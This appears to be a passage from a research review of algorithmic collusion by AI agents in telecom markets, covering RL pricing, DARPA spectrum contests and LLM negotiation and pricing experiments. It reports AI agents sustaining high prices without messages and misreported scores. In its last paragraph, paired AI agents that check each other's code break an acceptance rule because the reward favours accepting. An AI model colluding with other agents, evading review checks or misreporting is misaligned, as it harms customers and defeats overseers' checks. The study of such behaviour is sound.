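In the companion paper, Zai and Berry call the choice of 0.15 over 0.05 a mild form of coordination. They reserve the term "tacit collusion" for prices above every one-round equilibrium, sustained by reward and punishment. Some agents with longer memories priced above 0.15 but well below the cartel price. With three operators, each would have a smaller share to lose by undercutting, so 0.15 is no longer an equilibrium, and the agents' prices fell to 0.05.

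### High prices without a test for retaliation

The clearest case of prices above equilibrium came from agents that stopped exploring early. In most runs, the share of random choices shrank by 1% per round, halving about every 69 rounds. When it shrank by 10% per round, it halved in under seven rounds, and two agents settled on a price of around 0.35.

At that price, each operator earns 0.057. An operator that cut its fee to 0.25 would earn 0.094 in the next round, 65% more. A threat to return to 0.15 forever would deter the cut at any discount factor above about 0.6, so enforced collusion is possible in this market. But agents that explored so briefly may never have learned that a cut is profitable. Zai and Berry did not force an agent to cut its price and record the response, so their results show that prices were high but not why they stayed high.

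The effect of memory may reflect retaliation, because an agent that cannot see past actions cannot retaliate against them. But memory also makes learning harder. Two operators with ten fees each have 100 possible histories after one remembered round and 10,000 after two, so the agent gets less experience with each. Giving agents a memory of the same length filled with irrelevant data would separate the two explanations.

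The evidence is also thin because it consists of averages over six runs, with one fixed demand curve, at most three operators, and agents that all use the same algorithm. Zai and Berry set out to compare several algorithms but report results only for deep Q-networks, and the choice of algorithm may affect how much agents collude. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that deep learners colluded in every case when firms had limited capacity, but that some high prices were artefacts of poor exploration. It also found that methods that learn from their current behaviour colluded less than those that, like deep Q-networks, learn from stored experience.

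### A forced deviation on a power grid

An electricity grid resembles a shared band in that its lines have limited capacity. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained agents for four power plants that bid to supply a seven-node network. They simulated 18 versions of the market and picked three that looked suspicious. In those three, they let the agents settle and then ran the test that Zai and Berry left out, which was to make one plant bid for its own immediate profit and watch the others.

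In two of the three markets, rivals lowered their bids, which reduced the deviator's profit, and then gradually returned to their old bids. In one of these markets, one plant did not join the punishment, probably because the other two could punish the deviator without it. In the third market, no rival retaliated and the deviator kept its gain. Prices there were high because congested lines shielded the plants from competition.

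Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then trained agents that had almost no memory and gave little weight to future profit. The retaliation disappeared, but the bids mostly stayed about as high as before, so memory can affect retaliation and the price level separately. One weakness of the electricity study is that each agent's software could use information about the whole market during training, which rival firms would be unlikely to share. The three markets were also chosen for being suspicious, so the two-out-of-three result doesn't show how common such collusion is.

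### Scarcity and price cycles

Scarce capacity can make a price look collusive when it isn't. *On Oligopoly Spectrum Allocation Game in Cognitive Radio Networks with Capacity Constraints* (Xu, Lui and Chiu, 2009) models licence holders that sell spare spectrum. An operator with too little spectrum to meet demand raises its price until demand matches its supply, and its rival then raises its own price.

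Suppose each operator's demand is 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. With plenty of spectrum, both charge 0.67 at equilibrium, and a cartel would charge 1. If one operator has only 0.4 units to sell, its equilibrium price is 0.97 and its rival's is 0.74. An investigator who overlooked the shortage would score the first operator 0.91 on the collusion index. Xu and colleagues also found that when operators adjust their prices by trial and error, a high learning rate makes prices chaotic, as it does in the routing games.

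An average price can also hide a cycle. In *Game-theoretic Understanding of Price Dynamics in Mobile Communication Services* (2013), two mobile operators have no stable pair of prices. They slightly undercut each other until the price is so low that one does better by raising its price sharply, and then the undercutting starts again.

### Agents with different owners

Almost all research on algorithmic collusion gives every firm the same algorithm, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) examines what happens when each agent's owner picks its settings. The agents choose between three routes, one of which is a shortcut. At equilibrium, every agent takes the shortcut and the travel time is 2, whereas an even split over the other two routes would reduce it to 1.5.

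When all agents learned quickly from their own trips and slowly from information about the other routes, they cycled between the two outcomes and did better than equilibrium on average. But an individual agent gained by learning more slowly from its own trips and faster from the information about other routes. Once every owner chose settings to suit itself, little or none of the improvement remained. Rival operators would also tune their own agents, so simulations with identical learners may overstate how well agents coordinate, both in keeping prices high and in avoiding congestion on a shared network.

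*Market Driven Multi-domain Network Service Orchestration in 5G Networks* (Dieye, Jaafar and colleagues, 2020) simulated eight service providers, some richer than others, whose agents bid for one network owner's radio capacity. There were ten blocks of spectrum and each bidder needed four, so at most two could win a round. The network owner earned most when all eight competed. When two rich bidders colluded, they pushed more of the poor ones out of the market. The researchers had assigned those two to collude, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would do so on their own. A rule that guaranteed every bidder a turn kept poor bidders in, but it cost the owner revenue and barely reduced the rich bidders' profits, because their agents adjusted their bids to get around it.

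## Radio experiments and contests: agents that choose channels

Agents that choose channels have faced harder tests than the pricing studies, which only simulated operators. In some contests, separate teams built radios and ran them in the same band. The results depended heavily on how the organisers scored the radios, because an agent learns to give up a channel only if doing so raises its reward.

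### How a radio learns to share

In each round, a learning radio measures which parts of the band are busy, chooses where and when to transmit, and receives a reward based on what got through. It then updates its estimates much as a pricing agent does.

Listening before sending works well only if every neighbouring radio does the same. Yu, Liew and Wang (2019), in *Non-Uniform Time-Step Deep Q-Network*, give the example of a Wi-Fi device next to a radio that transmits in fixed time slots. The Wi-Fi device detects no signal and starts sending, then the other radio's slot begins and the two packets collide. The paper's agent instead learns by trial and error how to share the channel with its neighbours, without knowing which protocol they use. In simulations it coexisted with radios using Wi-Fi, fixed time slots and ALOHA, a scheme in which radios transmit without listening.

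Naparstek and Cohen did early work on how channel access changes when radios learn from individual or shared rewards. Yu and colleagues contrast their learner with earlier designs that maximised only the radio's own throughput. Their learner also counts its neighbours' throughput, and its owner can choose how much weight to give the network with the lowest throughput.

In the following example, a neighbour transmits at random in 20% of time slots, and a packet gets through only if nobody else transmits in the same slot. The learner's best policy depends on its reward.

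| What the reward counts | Slots in which the learner transmits | Slots in which its packet gets through | Slots in which the neighbour's gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own packets | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Everyone's packets added up | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| The sum of the logarithms of both throughputs | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| The lower of the two throughputs | 20% | 16% | 16% |

Rewarding the learner for the total packets delivered by all networks can still lead it to shut out its neighbour. Total traffic is highest when the learner takes every slot, so it learns the same policy as if it were rewarded only for its own packets. Adding up the logarithms of each network's throughput instead prevents this, because the score becomes extremely low when any network gets almost nothing through.

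To calculate a shared reward, the learner has to know how many of its neighbours' packets arrive. Yu and colleagues assume that the networks exchange these counts, which could give a rival a reason to misreport its own.

Boyarski and Leshem (2021) warn in *Medium Access Control protocol for Collaborative Spectrum Learning in Wireless Networks* that if every radio maximises its own reward, learning may end in a Nash equilibrium that is bad for everyone. They propose that radios instead divide the channels through a distributed auction. All the radios would have to run the same protocol, so rival operators would first have to agree on one.

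### Radars that learn to avoid each other

*Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi, 2026) describes radars trained to share a 100 MHz band without communicating. Each radar sends a pulse lasting about 10 microseconds and then listens for 19 times as long. It can detect which of 1,024 narrow slices of the band are busy, but not who is using them. For each pulse it picks a centre frequency and a bandwidth, which for the learning radars had to be at least about 10 MHz.

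The radars also had to avoid other signals in five settings. Four used recordings from two campus buildings in Oklahoma, with two bands recorded in each, and the fifth used a simulator. The radars trained on 80% of each recording, and the researchers tested them on the rest.

The main part of the reward for each pulse is

clean bandwidth − weight × colliding bandwidth

A radar also receives a small penalty for listening in a range that others use, and for changing its frequency or bandwidth, because such changes blur its measurements. The frequencies of its latest pulse count as reserved until its next one, so a newcomer to those frequencies incurs the collision penalty even if the two pulses never overlap in time.

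This reward already penalises interference with others. Suppose the penalty has a weight of 2 (an invented figure). A 10 MHz pulse with no collisions scores 10. A 20 MHz pulse that collides on 8 MHz has 12 MHz clear and scores 12 − 16 = −4, so the radar would choose the narrow pulse. Without the penalty, the wide pulse would score 12 and the radar would choose it instead. A rival operator's agent would have no such penalty unless its owner or a regulator added one.

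A simple rule called sense-and-avoid chooses the widest gap in the latest snapshot of the band. It earned the highest reward in all five settings when each radar was alone with the background signals. But when three radars used the rule at once, the average bandwidth in collision rose from less than 1 MHz to between 15 and 45 MHz, depending on the setting. A rival's pulse appears in only one of every 20 snapshots, so its reserved frequencies usually look free, and several radars choose the same wide gap.

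An engineer who tested radios one at a time would therefore have chosen the worst rule for a band shared with rivals. Engineers can easily end up testing this way. For example, one simulator could train only one learning radio at a time until its designers extended it in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Cognitive Radio Applications* (2024).

Elliott and colleagues accept that a longer memory would partly fix sense-and-avoid. A version that stored the last 20 snapshots would have included every rival's latest pulse and been a fairer comparison for the learners.

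Their own learner, M-FOS, has an outer program that tunes how the agent learns. In all five settings, groups of three M-FOS radars earned more reward than groups of three using sense-and-avoid or either of two standard learning methods. They did so mostly by transmitting on little more than the 10 MHz minimum, but an operator with customers to serve would want more spectrum. Their average reward was still slightly below zero because penalties outweighed what they earned from clean bandwidth.

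The rewards are hard to compare between settings, apparently because their scales differ. Three sense-and-avoid radars scored −20.2 in one setting with 41 MHz in collision, and −1.1 in another with 45 MHz in collision. The collision figures are probably more reliable for comparison. By that measure, groups that mixed three learning methods did roughly as well as three copies of M-FOS, which is encouraging because rival operators may not run the same software.

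Staying on one frequency also worked surprisingly well. In a test with five different radars operating at once, one picked a random frequency at the start and never changed it. It came second in the simulated band, ahead of two of the three learning radars. This was a single experiment and the radar may have been lucky, but a radio that stays on one frequency is also easy for others to avoid.

Training alone first helped the learners. For one of them, it cut the time needed to reach stable behavior among others from about 300,000 processing intervals to 110,000. Pricing agents that trained separately mostly failed to coordinate, but a radio agent benefits from avoiding a busy frequency no matter who is using it.

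Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded signals could not react to the radars. A real Wi-Fi network might have slowed down or changed channels when a radar transmitted over it, and the radar would then have had to adapt again.

### The first contest

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran two contests that put independently built radios in one band. In the first, the Spectrum Challenge of 2013 and 2014, every team used the same hardware and a 5 MHz band, so only the software differed. That challenge included two tournaments with opposite incentives.

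In the competitive tournament, two teams raced to deliver 15,000 packets, and either could jam the other. IEEE Spectrum's *Radio Wrestlers Fight It Out at the DARPA Spectrum Challenge* reports that interference in the preliminary round was so heavy that sometimes neither team got anything through. This resembles the one-slot game in which every operator transmits across the whole band. DARPA then made adjustments to reduce interference, and jamming was less common in the final. By then, many of the radios could also sense the band and adapt in real time, so it is unclear how much DARPA's adjustments contributed.

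In the cooperative tournament, three teams shared the band. A team's score was its own delivered packets plus those of the more successful of its two rivals. If the teams delivered 6,000, 5,000 and 1,000 packets, they scored 11,000, 11,000 and 7,000. Each strong team therefore had a reason to leave room for the other. But the weakest team's packets did not add to any other team's score, so the two strong teams lost no points by crowding it out.

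Efficient Spectrum, a team of two engineers, won the competitive tournament and came second in the cooperative one, behind Tennessee Technological University.

In one match, a team began its transmission by drawing its logo on the display of radio frequencies, and this somehow stopped its opponent from starting, which surprised both teams and the organiser. An operator whose network failed like this could easily suspect deliberate jamming. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA's AI Spectrum Management Challenge Completes Its First Round* points out that such a failure is harder to reconstruct than a car crash, because a radio cannot hear others while it transmits.

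### A score tied to the weakest network

DARPA's second contest, the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, ran from 2016 to 2019. Its manager, Paul Tilghman, said at the launch that earlier DARPA challenges had rewarded teams for dominating, while this one would reward the team that "shares most intelligently" (DARPA, 2016). More than 30 teams took part. According to MIT Technology Review's *DARPA is betting on AI* (2019), they first had to build a radio, then make it exchange information with other teams' radios, and finally add machine learning.

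The matches took place in Colosseum, a room of 128 radios connected by cable to computers that simulated how signals travel through a town or a wildfire zone. In a full match, five teams each ran a network of ten radios in the same band, often 20 MHz wide, without knowing how the other teams' radios worked.

The networks had a common reporting language. One radio in each network acted as a gateway and reported to the other gateways over a separate link. Its reports covered where its network's radios were, which frequencies they used and how well the network was scoring.

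In the contest's first event, in December 2017, DARPA scored radios on how well they shared spectrum with one another and with its own test bots (DARPA, 2017). *Jammers, wildfires and malls* (Hill, 2018) describes the clearer test DARPA used a year later. Each team first got 5 MHz to itself, as under a fixed licence, and DARPA recorded how well it did. Then all five teams shared the whole band. A team passed only if it and the other four all beat their earlier results. Each team had five attempts, and six of the 15 teams passed. Sharing could therefore beat a fixed division for everyone at once, though most teams did not achieve this.

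By 2019, each team had a threshold to reach, and its score for each moment of a match followed this rule:

- If every team reached its threshold, each team scored its own points.
- If any team fell short, every team scored only as much as the lowest.

Suppose the threshold is 50 points, and team A decides how many channels to leave to the others.

| Team A's choice | A's own points | Weakest team's points | A's score |
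|---|---|---|---|
| Takes many channels | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Gives up some | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Gives up more | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Team A does best by giving up just enough channels for the weakest team to reach the threshold. Jameel, Mohamed and colleagues (2020), who competed in the contest, explain in *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction* that no team could win simply by being greedy. But once every team had reached the threshold, taking more spectrum helped again, as long as no team dropped back below it.

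MIT Lincoln Laboratory, one of the two groups that designed the scenarios, notes in *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2018) that networks gain from using spectrum greedily when they do not interfere with one another. A good agent therefore had to work out whether it needed to cooperate at all.

### How the winners chose their channels

The eventual winner was GatorWings, from the University of Florida. Bowyer, Greene and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Cooperative/Competitive Dynamic Spectrum Access*, describe the rules that the team wrote by hand for choosing channels. With two rivals in the band, they worked like this:

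| Rivals' reported scores | What GatorWings did |
|---|---|
| Both below the threshold and far behind GatorWings | Cut its number of channels sharply |
| One above the threshold, the other far below | Kept the same number, but avoided the weaker rival's channels |
| At least one below, but both close to the threshold | Allowed itself one more channel |
| Both above, neither ahead of GatorWings | Added one channel |
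| Both above, at least one ahead of GatorWings | Added channels quickly |

These rules closely follow the scoring. The radio helps a rival whose low score would reduce its own, and competes once this is no longer a risk.

The same is true of which channels the radio took. It first used channels that no rival wanted, then those of rivals that were above the threshold or ahead of the radio, and as a last resort those of struggling rivals. Shea and Wong used a similar order after the contest in *A Deep Q-Learning Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Experiment*, and said openly that taking a leader's channels adds capacity and also interferes with a team that is doing better. Shea's lessons from the contest, in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (2020), include "channels to jam" among the settings that the radio adapted. The radio targeted rivals for scoring well, whether or not they had deviated from anything,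 so this isn't retaliation as in a repeated game.

GatorWings also built a version that learned. It recognised previous rivals by the style of their messages and used a separate agent for each. Each agent's inputs were both teams' scores relative to the threshold, whether the rival had the lowest score, how much bandwidth the rival used, and how much of that bandwidth GatorWings was already using. The agent chose how much of the rival's spectrum to use, and its reward was the match score.

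Bowyer and colleagues compared the handwritten rules with the learner in ten pairs of matches against the same rivals. The two did about equally well in five pairs, the handwritten rules did better in four, and the learner did better in one. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, especially because the teams' positions on the map could differ within a pair. The learner sometimes used too many channels, perhaps because aggressive channel use had worked well in training matches where the networks were far apart.

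In the last weeks of the contest, rival teams changed their strategies quickly. GatorWings' learner had trained on older matches and could not keep up, so the team switched to the handwritten rules, according to Shea, who co-led it. DARPA (2019) credited the victory to reinforcement learning, but Shea's account is probably more reliable on how the team finished. Boyarski and Leshem report that Zylinium, which came third, treated channel choice as an optimisation problem and solved it with standard software.

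### Wrong reports and unstable channels

A team below its threshold had to report its true score. A team at or above it could report the threshold instead and so hide how far ahead it was. DARPA checked some reports on scores and spectrum use. When every team reported the threshold, the handwritten rules could no longer determine which team was ahead.

In one of the ten pairs of matches, both rivals reported high scores but achieved low ones. The handwritten rules treated the reports as accurate and claimed more and more channels. The learner used fewer channels, apparently because it had learned to discount these two teams' reports. Every team still scored very low, because the lowest score counted for all.

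Bowyer and colleagues do not explain why the reports were wrong, but a mistake seems more likely than a lie, because a network that overstates its score invites others to take its channels. A network would gain more by understating its score, since rivals following rules like those of GatorWings would then back off. DARPA's checks were meant to catch false reports, and operators without an outside body to check them would need something similar.

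The scoring rule also made strong teams depend on weak ones. GatorWings never saw the two misreporting teams reach the threshold in its matches with them, so restraint would not have helped. A team with a poor radio could benefit from its rivals' restraint and still hold down their scores.

A network earned points for a call or video only after the service had worked for a set time, such as ten seconds, so a radio that kept changing channels could lose points even if each new channel was good. Bowyer and colleagues admit that the number of channels their handwritten rules chose could oscillate in some scenarios.

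Jameel and colleagues, whose team was from Purdue University, recorded an average of 35 channel switches per link in one series of practice matches and 21 in the next. Their team had randomised some of its channel choices in the first series, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Channels changed often, but these figures don't measure how many of the changes were reactions to rivals.

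### The final, and a more controlled test

Ten teams reached the final in Los Angeles in October 2019. After each of the first five rounds, the two lowest-scoring teams played each other and the loser was eliminated. The five remaining teams then played a last round, in which they also had to protect older radio systems that were sensitive to interference. In another scenario, the band shrank from 20 MHz to 10 MHz and then to 5 MHz.

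GatorWings won $2 million, beating MarmotE, a team of current and former Vanderbilt University researchers, by one point. GatorWings had narrowly escaped elimination twice, according to Hill in *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*. MarmotE had come first in 2017 and second in 2018, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt team wins $1M in DARPA Spectrum Challenge finale* (2019). The one-point margin gives little reason to think that GatorWings' method was better than MarmotE's.

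Tilghman said the radios fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the band as static or coarse sharing would allow. Hill's report does not explain the calculation. The 2018 event gives firmer evidence for sharing, because each team had to beat its own result on a fixed channel.

Shea and Wong later ran a more controlled experiment in Colosseum. Five networks with identical radios and identical learning agents shared 20 MHz, and each received the lowest score among the five. The agents chose how many channels to use, while fixed rules picked which ones. Over five runs the average score was 16,751, which is 48% higher than the 11,313 scored when each network used an equal 4 MHz share.

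The gain came from two of the networks being far enough apart to use the same 5 MHz without disturbing each other. This let each of the five agents use 5 MHz most of the time, a total of 25 MHz in a 20 MHz band. The channel plan still broke down briefly from time to time because the agents made their decisions at different moments. The agents lost points because of these interruptions, even though all five had the same goal.

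### Points instead of customers

Shea concluded from the contest that the scoring rules drive how radios share spectrum. The teams' designs support this conclusion, since GatorWings' radio helped weak rivals and interfered with strong ones exactly when the scoring rewarded it. A regulator could similarly penalise operators when a neighbour's service falls below a minimum.

Without such a rule, rival firms may have the opposite incentive, because they could profit from the weakest network's trouble. If interference makes one operator's calls drop, some of its customers may move to the operator that caused it. No network could win users from a rival in the contest, because DARPA gave each one its traffic.

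If the contest's rule were copied so closely that every operator earned only as much as the weakest, operators would no longer profit from interference, but they wouldn't profit from better service or lower prices either. A minimum standard harms competition less because operators can still compete once everyone meets it. But it requires honest measurements, since an operator could exaggerate its problems to push a rival off a channel.

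The contests also had no prices, so they cannot show whether radios that learn to stay on separate channels would help their owners charge more. A newcomer could not enter during a match, and an established network could not try to keep one out. In the scenario that Bowyer and colleagues studied, a match lasted only 15 minutes. Teams met again in later matches, but they were competing for a prize rather than for market share over many years.

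Shea lists incentives and enforcement among the problems that need work before radios can share spectrum this way outside a contest. In the contest, DARPA set the incentives and checked the reports itself.

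## Language-model agents that negotiate and set prices

The radios in DARPA's contest could exchange reports but could not bargain. An agent built on a language model can make an offer, give a reason for it and answer a counter-offer. It can propose an outcome directly instead of finding one by trial and error, and the other side can check the offer before anything on the network changes. Two such agents could also agree to keep a price high, although in several experiments language models kept prices high without exchanging messages.

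### One negotiation, step by step

In *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (Chergui, Catalan Cid and colleagues, 2025), two agents bargain over one slice of a simulated mobile network, a share that the operator reserves for one service. The radio agent tries to save energy by using less bandwidth. The edge agent tries to reduce delay by speeding up the processors that handle the data before transmission. The service contract caps the delay at 10 ms, and the radio agent is instructed to stay below 9 ms. Radio power depends only on bandwidth, at 10 watts per 20 MHz.

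Both agents use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each has to test its offers on a digital twin, a simulation of the network, before it sends them. It can then propose a configuration, accept the other agent's proposal, or declare that no agreement is possible. A proposal contains a bandwidth, a processor speed and a reason in words. One of the negotiations went like this:

1. The radio agent tests 20 MHz with a processor speed of 30 GHz (many cores added together). The twin predicts a delay of 10.87 ms, which is over the limit. It tries 25 MHz and gets 10.87 ms again, presumably because the processors are the bottleneck. It has no valid offer to make in this round.
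2. The edge agent proposes 40 MHz and 45 GHz, for a predicted 3.91 ms and 20 watts.
3. The radio agent replies that this is faster than necessary and proposes 30 MHz with the same processor speed, for 7.27 ms and 15 watts.
4. The edge agent accepts. The network then delivers a delay of 7.19 ms and uses 25% less energy than it would at 40 MHz.

The written reasons were less reliable than the numbers. In step 2, the edge agent wrote that its test had given 10.27 ms, while the software attached a prediction of 3.91 ms to the same message. An operator dealing with a rival's agent would be wise to check the offer itself and give the explanation little weight.

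Chergui and colleagues counted a negotiation as failed if the agents hadn't agreed after eight rounds. Agents with no memory of earlier negotiations failed in 9 of 50 trials, and agents with an ordinary memory, which mostly returned recent successes, failed in 7 of 50. The researchers then built a memory that favours past failures and a wider variety of cases, and agents using it failed in 2 of 50. With so few trials, the difference between 7 and 2 could be chance.

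Rivals would probably find it harder to agree. These two agents consult the same memory, which competitors would be reluctant to share. The radio agent also has instructions to accept a poor compromise in the last two rounds, so a rival that knew this could refuse every proposal until round seven.

### Tenants of one network

Other telecom experiments come a little closer to rivalry, because their agents act for tenants, firms that rent slices of one operator's network. In *Symbiotic Agents* (Chatzistefanidis and Nikaein, 2025), tenants' agents negotiate service levels. Language models are unreliable with exact quantities, so an optimiser first calculates a range of sensible bids and adds it to the model's prompt. This pairing cut decision errors to about a fifth of those made by language models alone. In a demonstration on a 5G test network, flexible service levels reduced over-use of the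 radio network by about 44%.

A control cycle using small language models took 82 ms, which is fast enough for the middle control loop of a mobile network. Some language models can therefore run outside the slowest loop.

A second type of agent in the same study adjusts a controller's step size, which plays the same role as k in the example of operators shifting traffic to the quieter link. When the signal got worse and the controller needed too many steps, the model raised the step size in stages from 0.3 to 1.5. This works for one controller, but if two rivals' agents each did it on a shared link, they could easily overshoot together.

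*Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) added a broker between the tenants. Its optimiser calculates three offers under which no tenant could do better without another doing worse. Each tenant's agent reads its owner's goals, the other agents' messages, live measurements and the relevant regulations, then picks an offer. The agents reached agreement in one round. Other agents score each message for trustworthiness and can issue warnings, fines or credits.

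Compared with a fixed allocation on a 5G test network, Agoran raised throughput for broadband tenants by 37%, cut delay for time-critical services by 73%, and used 8.3% fewer blocks of radio capacity. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the negotiation from that of the optimiser. Picking one of the three offers at random might have achieved much of the gain.

The parties in these three experiments are departments or tenants of one network, not rival operators. The operator of a single network can measure every party's traffic, work out which offers are feasible and enforce the result. Rivals would have to give their traffic data to a broker or bargain without a broker.

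### What the A2A protocol leaves to strategy

Agents from different firms also need a common message format. Google announced one, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations had adopted it by 2026. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card that lists what it can do. Another agent sends it a task in a structured message, and both can follow the task's status until it is completed, fails or is rejected. Neither agent sees the other's instructions or internal state.

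The A2A protocol has no rules about strategy. An agent can bluff, give in too early or miss a deal that would benefit both sides, and its messages will still be valid. Albayaydh and Zhao therefore wrote stricter formats for bargaining and auctions that fit inside A2A messages. They also added a checker to block messages that break the rules, such as an offer made after the deadline.

In the bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second values A at 1 and B at 2. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their combined value is 400, the maximum. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but yields only 300, or 75% of the maximum. Giving each agent 60 units of the good it prefers and 40 of the other yields 320, or 80%.

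Two of Meta's Llama models played 30 trials under each condition. When they reached a deal, they achieved these shares of the maximum:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% | 76% |
| Fixed message format | 76% | 84% |
| Fixed format with checker | 78% | 83% |

The agents thus did little better than an even split. The fixed format helped them reach a deal, which they did in every trial that used it. The checker made results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, but barely changed the average.

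In the auction, three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, no agent can do better than bidding its true value. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid 90 in all 30 auctions. With Llama 3.1, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The agent with the highest valuation won every time with both models, so checking only the winners would not have revealed the difference. But a bid of 75 would have lost the item to a rival bidding 80, and a bid of 100 would have won it at a loss against a rival bidding 95.

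Both models are small, and stronger ones may bargain better. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the task was too hard for the model, and the test also had faults.

### High prices without messages

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learners. The agents exchange no messages. Each sees its own prices, sales and profits and its rivals' prices for up to 100 past rounds, then sets a price. Each agent's instructions include a discount factor, which is 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for agents that should care only about the current round. Most experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per set-up.

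Two patient agents settled at 1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price of 1.47. They took about 195 rounds, including the 100 rounds of similar prices that counted as settling, while the Q-learners in the large audit trained for two million. At one price a minute, 195 rounds take just over three hours. Two impatient agents charged the competitive price, and a patient agent paired with an impatient one settled at 1.62, 10% above the competitive price.

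The competitive price is 1.47 with two sellers and falls as more sellers enter. The price was 36% above 1.47 with three patient agents, 11% above it with four, and 3% above it with five, so these percentages understate how far each group's price was above the competitive price for its own number of sellers. The last three columns of this table follow from the market's demand formula.

| Patient agents | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Cartel price for this number | Collusion index |
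|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three agents charged the full cartel price of 2.00, though perhaps partly by luck, since that is an obvious round number. The prices of five agents never settled within 1,000 rounds, but the lowest final price averaged 15% above the competitive price for five sellers, so the 3% figure makes the market look more competitive than it was.

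Keppo and colleagues judged collusion by how high and how stable prices were. They did not test how the other agents would respond if one were forced to cut its price, so it is unclear whether the threat of retaliation kept prices high. The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, but the researchers did not treat these statements as proof of what caused the prices.

Some of the high prices were probably mistakes. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the cartel price. Customers paid far more than under competition, but by the demand formula each firm earned only about 0.24 per round, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 in a cartel. Two impatient agents made the opposite mistake and charged 1.05, barely above cost. When instructed to avoid collusion, the patient pair charged 1.04. At that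 price a firm would earn about a tenth of its competitive profit, so few operators would adopt such instructions voluntarily.

Language models can also keep prices high by limiting supply. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had models choose how much to produce and invest, and the models produced less than the equilibrium amount. The highest prices were double the equilibrium price according to the main text, but triple according to the abstract. Zai and Berry's quantity-setting learners, by contrast, stayed close to equilibrium. Deshpande and Jacobson restored competitive prices by making the few largest firms always choose the most profitable response to recent market results. In a country with three or four mobile networks, that could mean regulating most of the market.

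### What an agent can see

Collusion should be harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's prices. Keppo and colleagues derive a condition for this:

discount factor ≥ gain from a price cut / (gain from the cut + chance of detection × loss per round from punishment)

In this market, a firm gains 0.075 by undercutting a cartel and loses 0.114 per round when punished. A discount factor of 0.40 is enough to deter the cut if the rival always notices it, but the factor has to be 0.87 if the rival has a one-in-ten chance of noticing.

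In the experiment, one of two patient agents could not see its rival's prices, and the average price fell to 7% above the competitive level. In one run, this agent stayed at 1.60 while its rival settled at 1.55. The agent could still see its own sales, which in this market change only when one of the two prices does, so it could have worked out that its rival was undercutting it. Apparently it did not. With GPT-5-mini, hiding the rival's prices from one agent only reduced the price from 57% to 42% above the competitive level.

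*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a tougher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, as happens among the entrants on Zai and Berry's shared band. Agents that received the full record of past rounds, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Agents that received only a summary of their own results, and revised their pricing every 25 rounds, competed until prices were close to cost.

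Of the features changed one at a time, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects. With full histories and visible rival prices, 96 to 99% of the agents' written notes discussed how to handle the rival, compared with 3 to 6% when agents had only a summary and could not see the rival's prices. An engineer might choose summaries to save computing costs without realising that this also affects what customers pay.

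Agents that set confidential roaming rates would probably see little of what rivals charge each other. This secrecy may help customers when the agents are language models, but it isn't guaranteed to, because Q-learning agents that always faced the same rival kept prices high even when they couldn't see its prices.

### Replacing one of the agents

An operator or a regulator might try to end collusion by replacing an agent. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried this in a small pricing pilot with OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. Two firms competed in each of five markets for 30 rounds. Cahyono counted a market as collusive once both firms had twice set prices between about 1.70 and 2.3, a range around the cartel price. Three markets met this test, and the other two stayed above the cartel price.

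Cahyono then continued each of the three collusive markets for ten more rounds, in three versions. Both prices stayed in the range in all 30 rounds when both agents were kept, in 9 of 30 when one was replaced, and in 1 of 30 when both were replaced. The new agents started near the highest price they had been shown, so they ended the collusion by charging even more. Counting only collusive rounds would therefore make replacement look successful even though it raised prices.

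Cahyono considers the pilot unusable as a test because new agents had no habit of competitive pricing to return to. In the audit of Q-learners, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level when agents changed partners.

Cahyono's main experiment had a clearer baseline but did not involve prices. Two agents check each other's programming work. A rule allows them to accept the work only after reading a complete log, but the log is always too long to send. The reward favours accepting, and collusion here means that both agents accept anyway. New agents follow the rule at first, and most pairs of one model, GPT-6-Luna, took several rounds to start breaking it.

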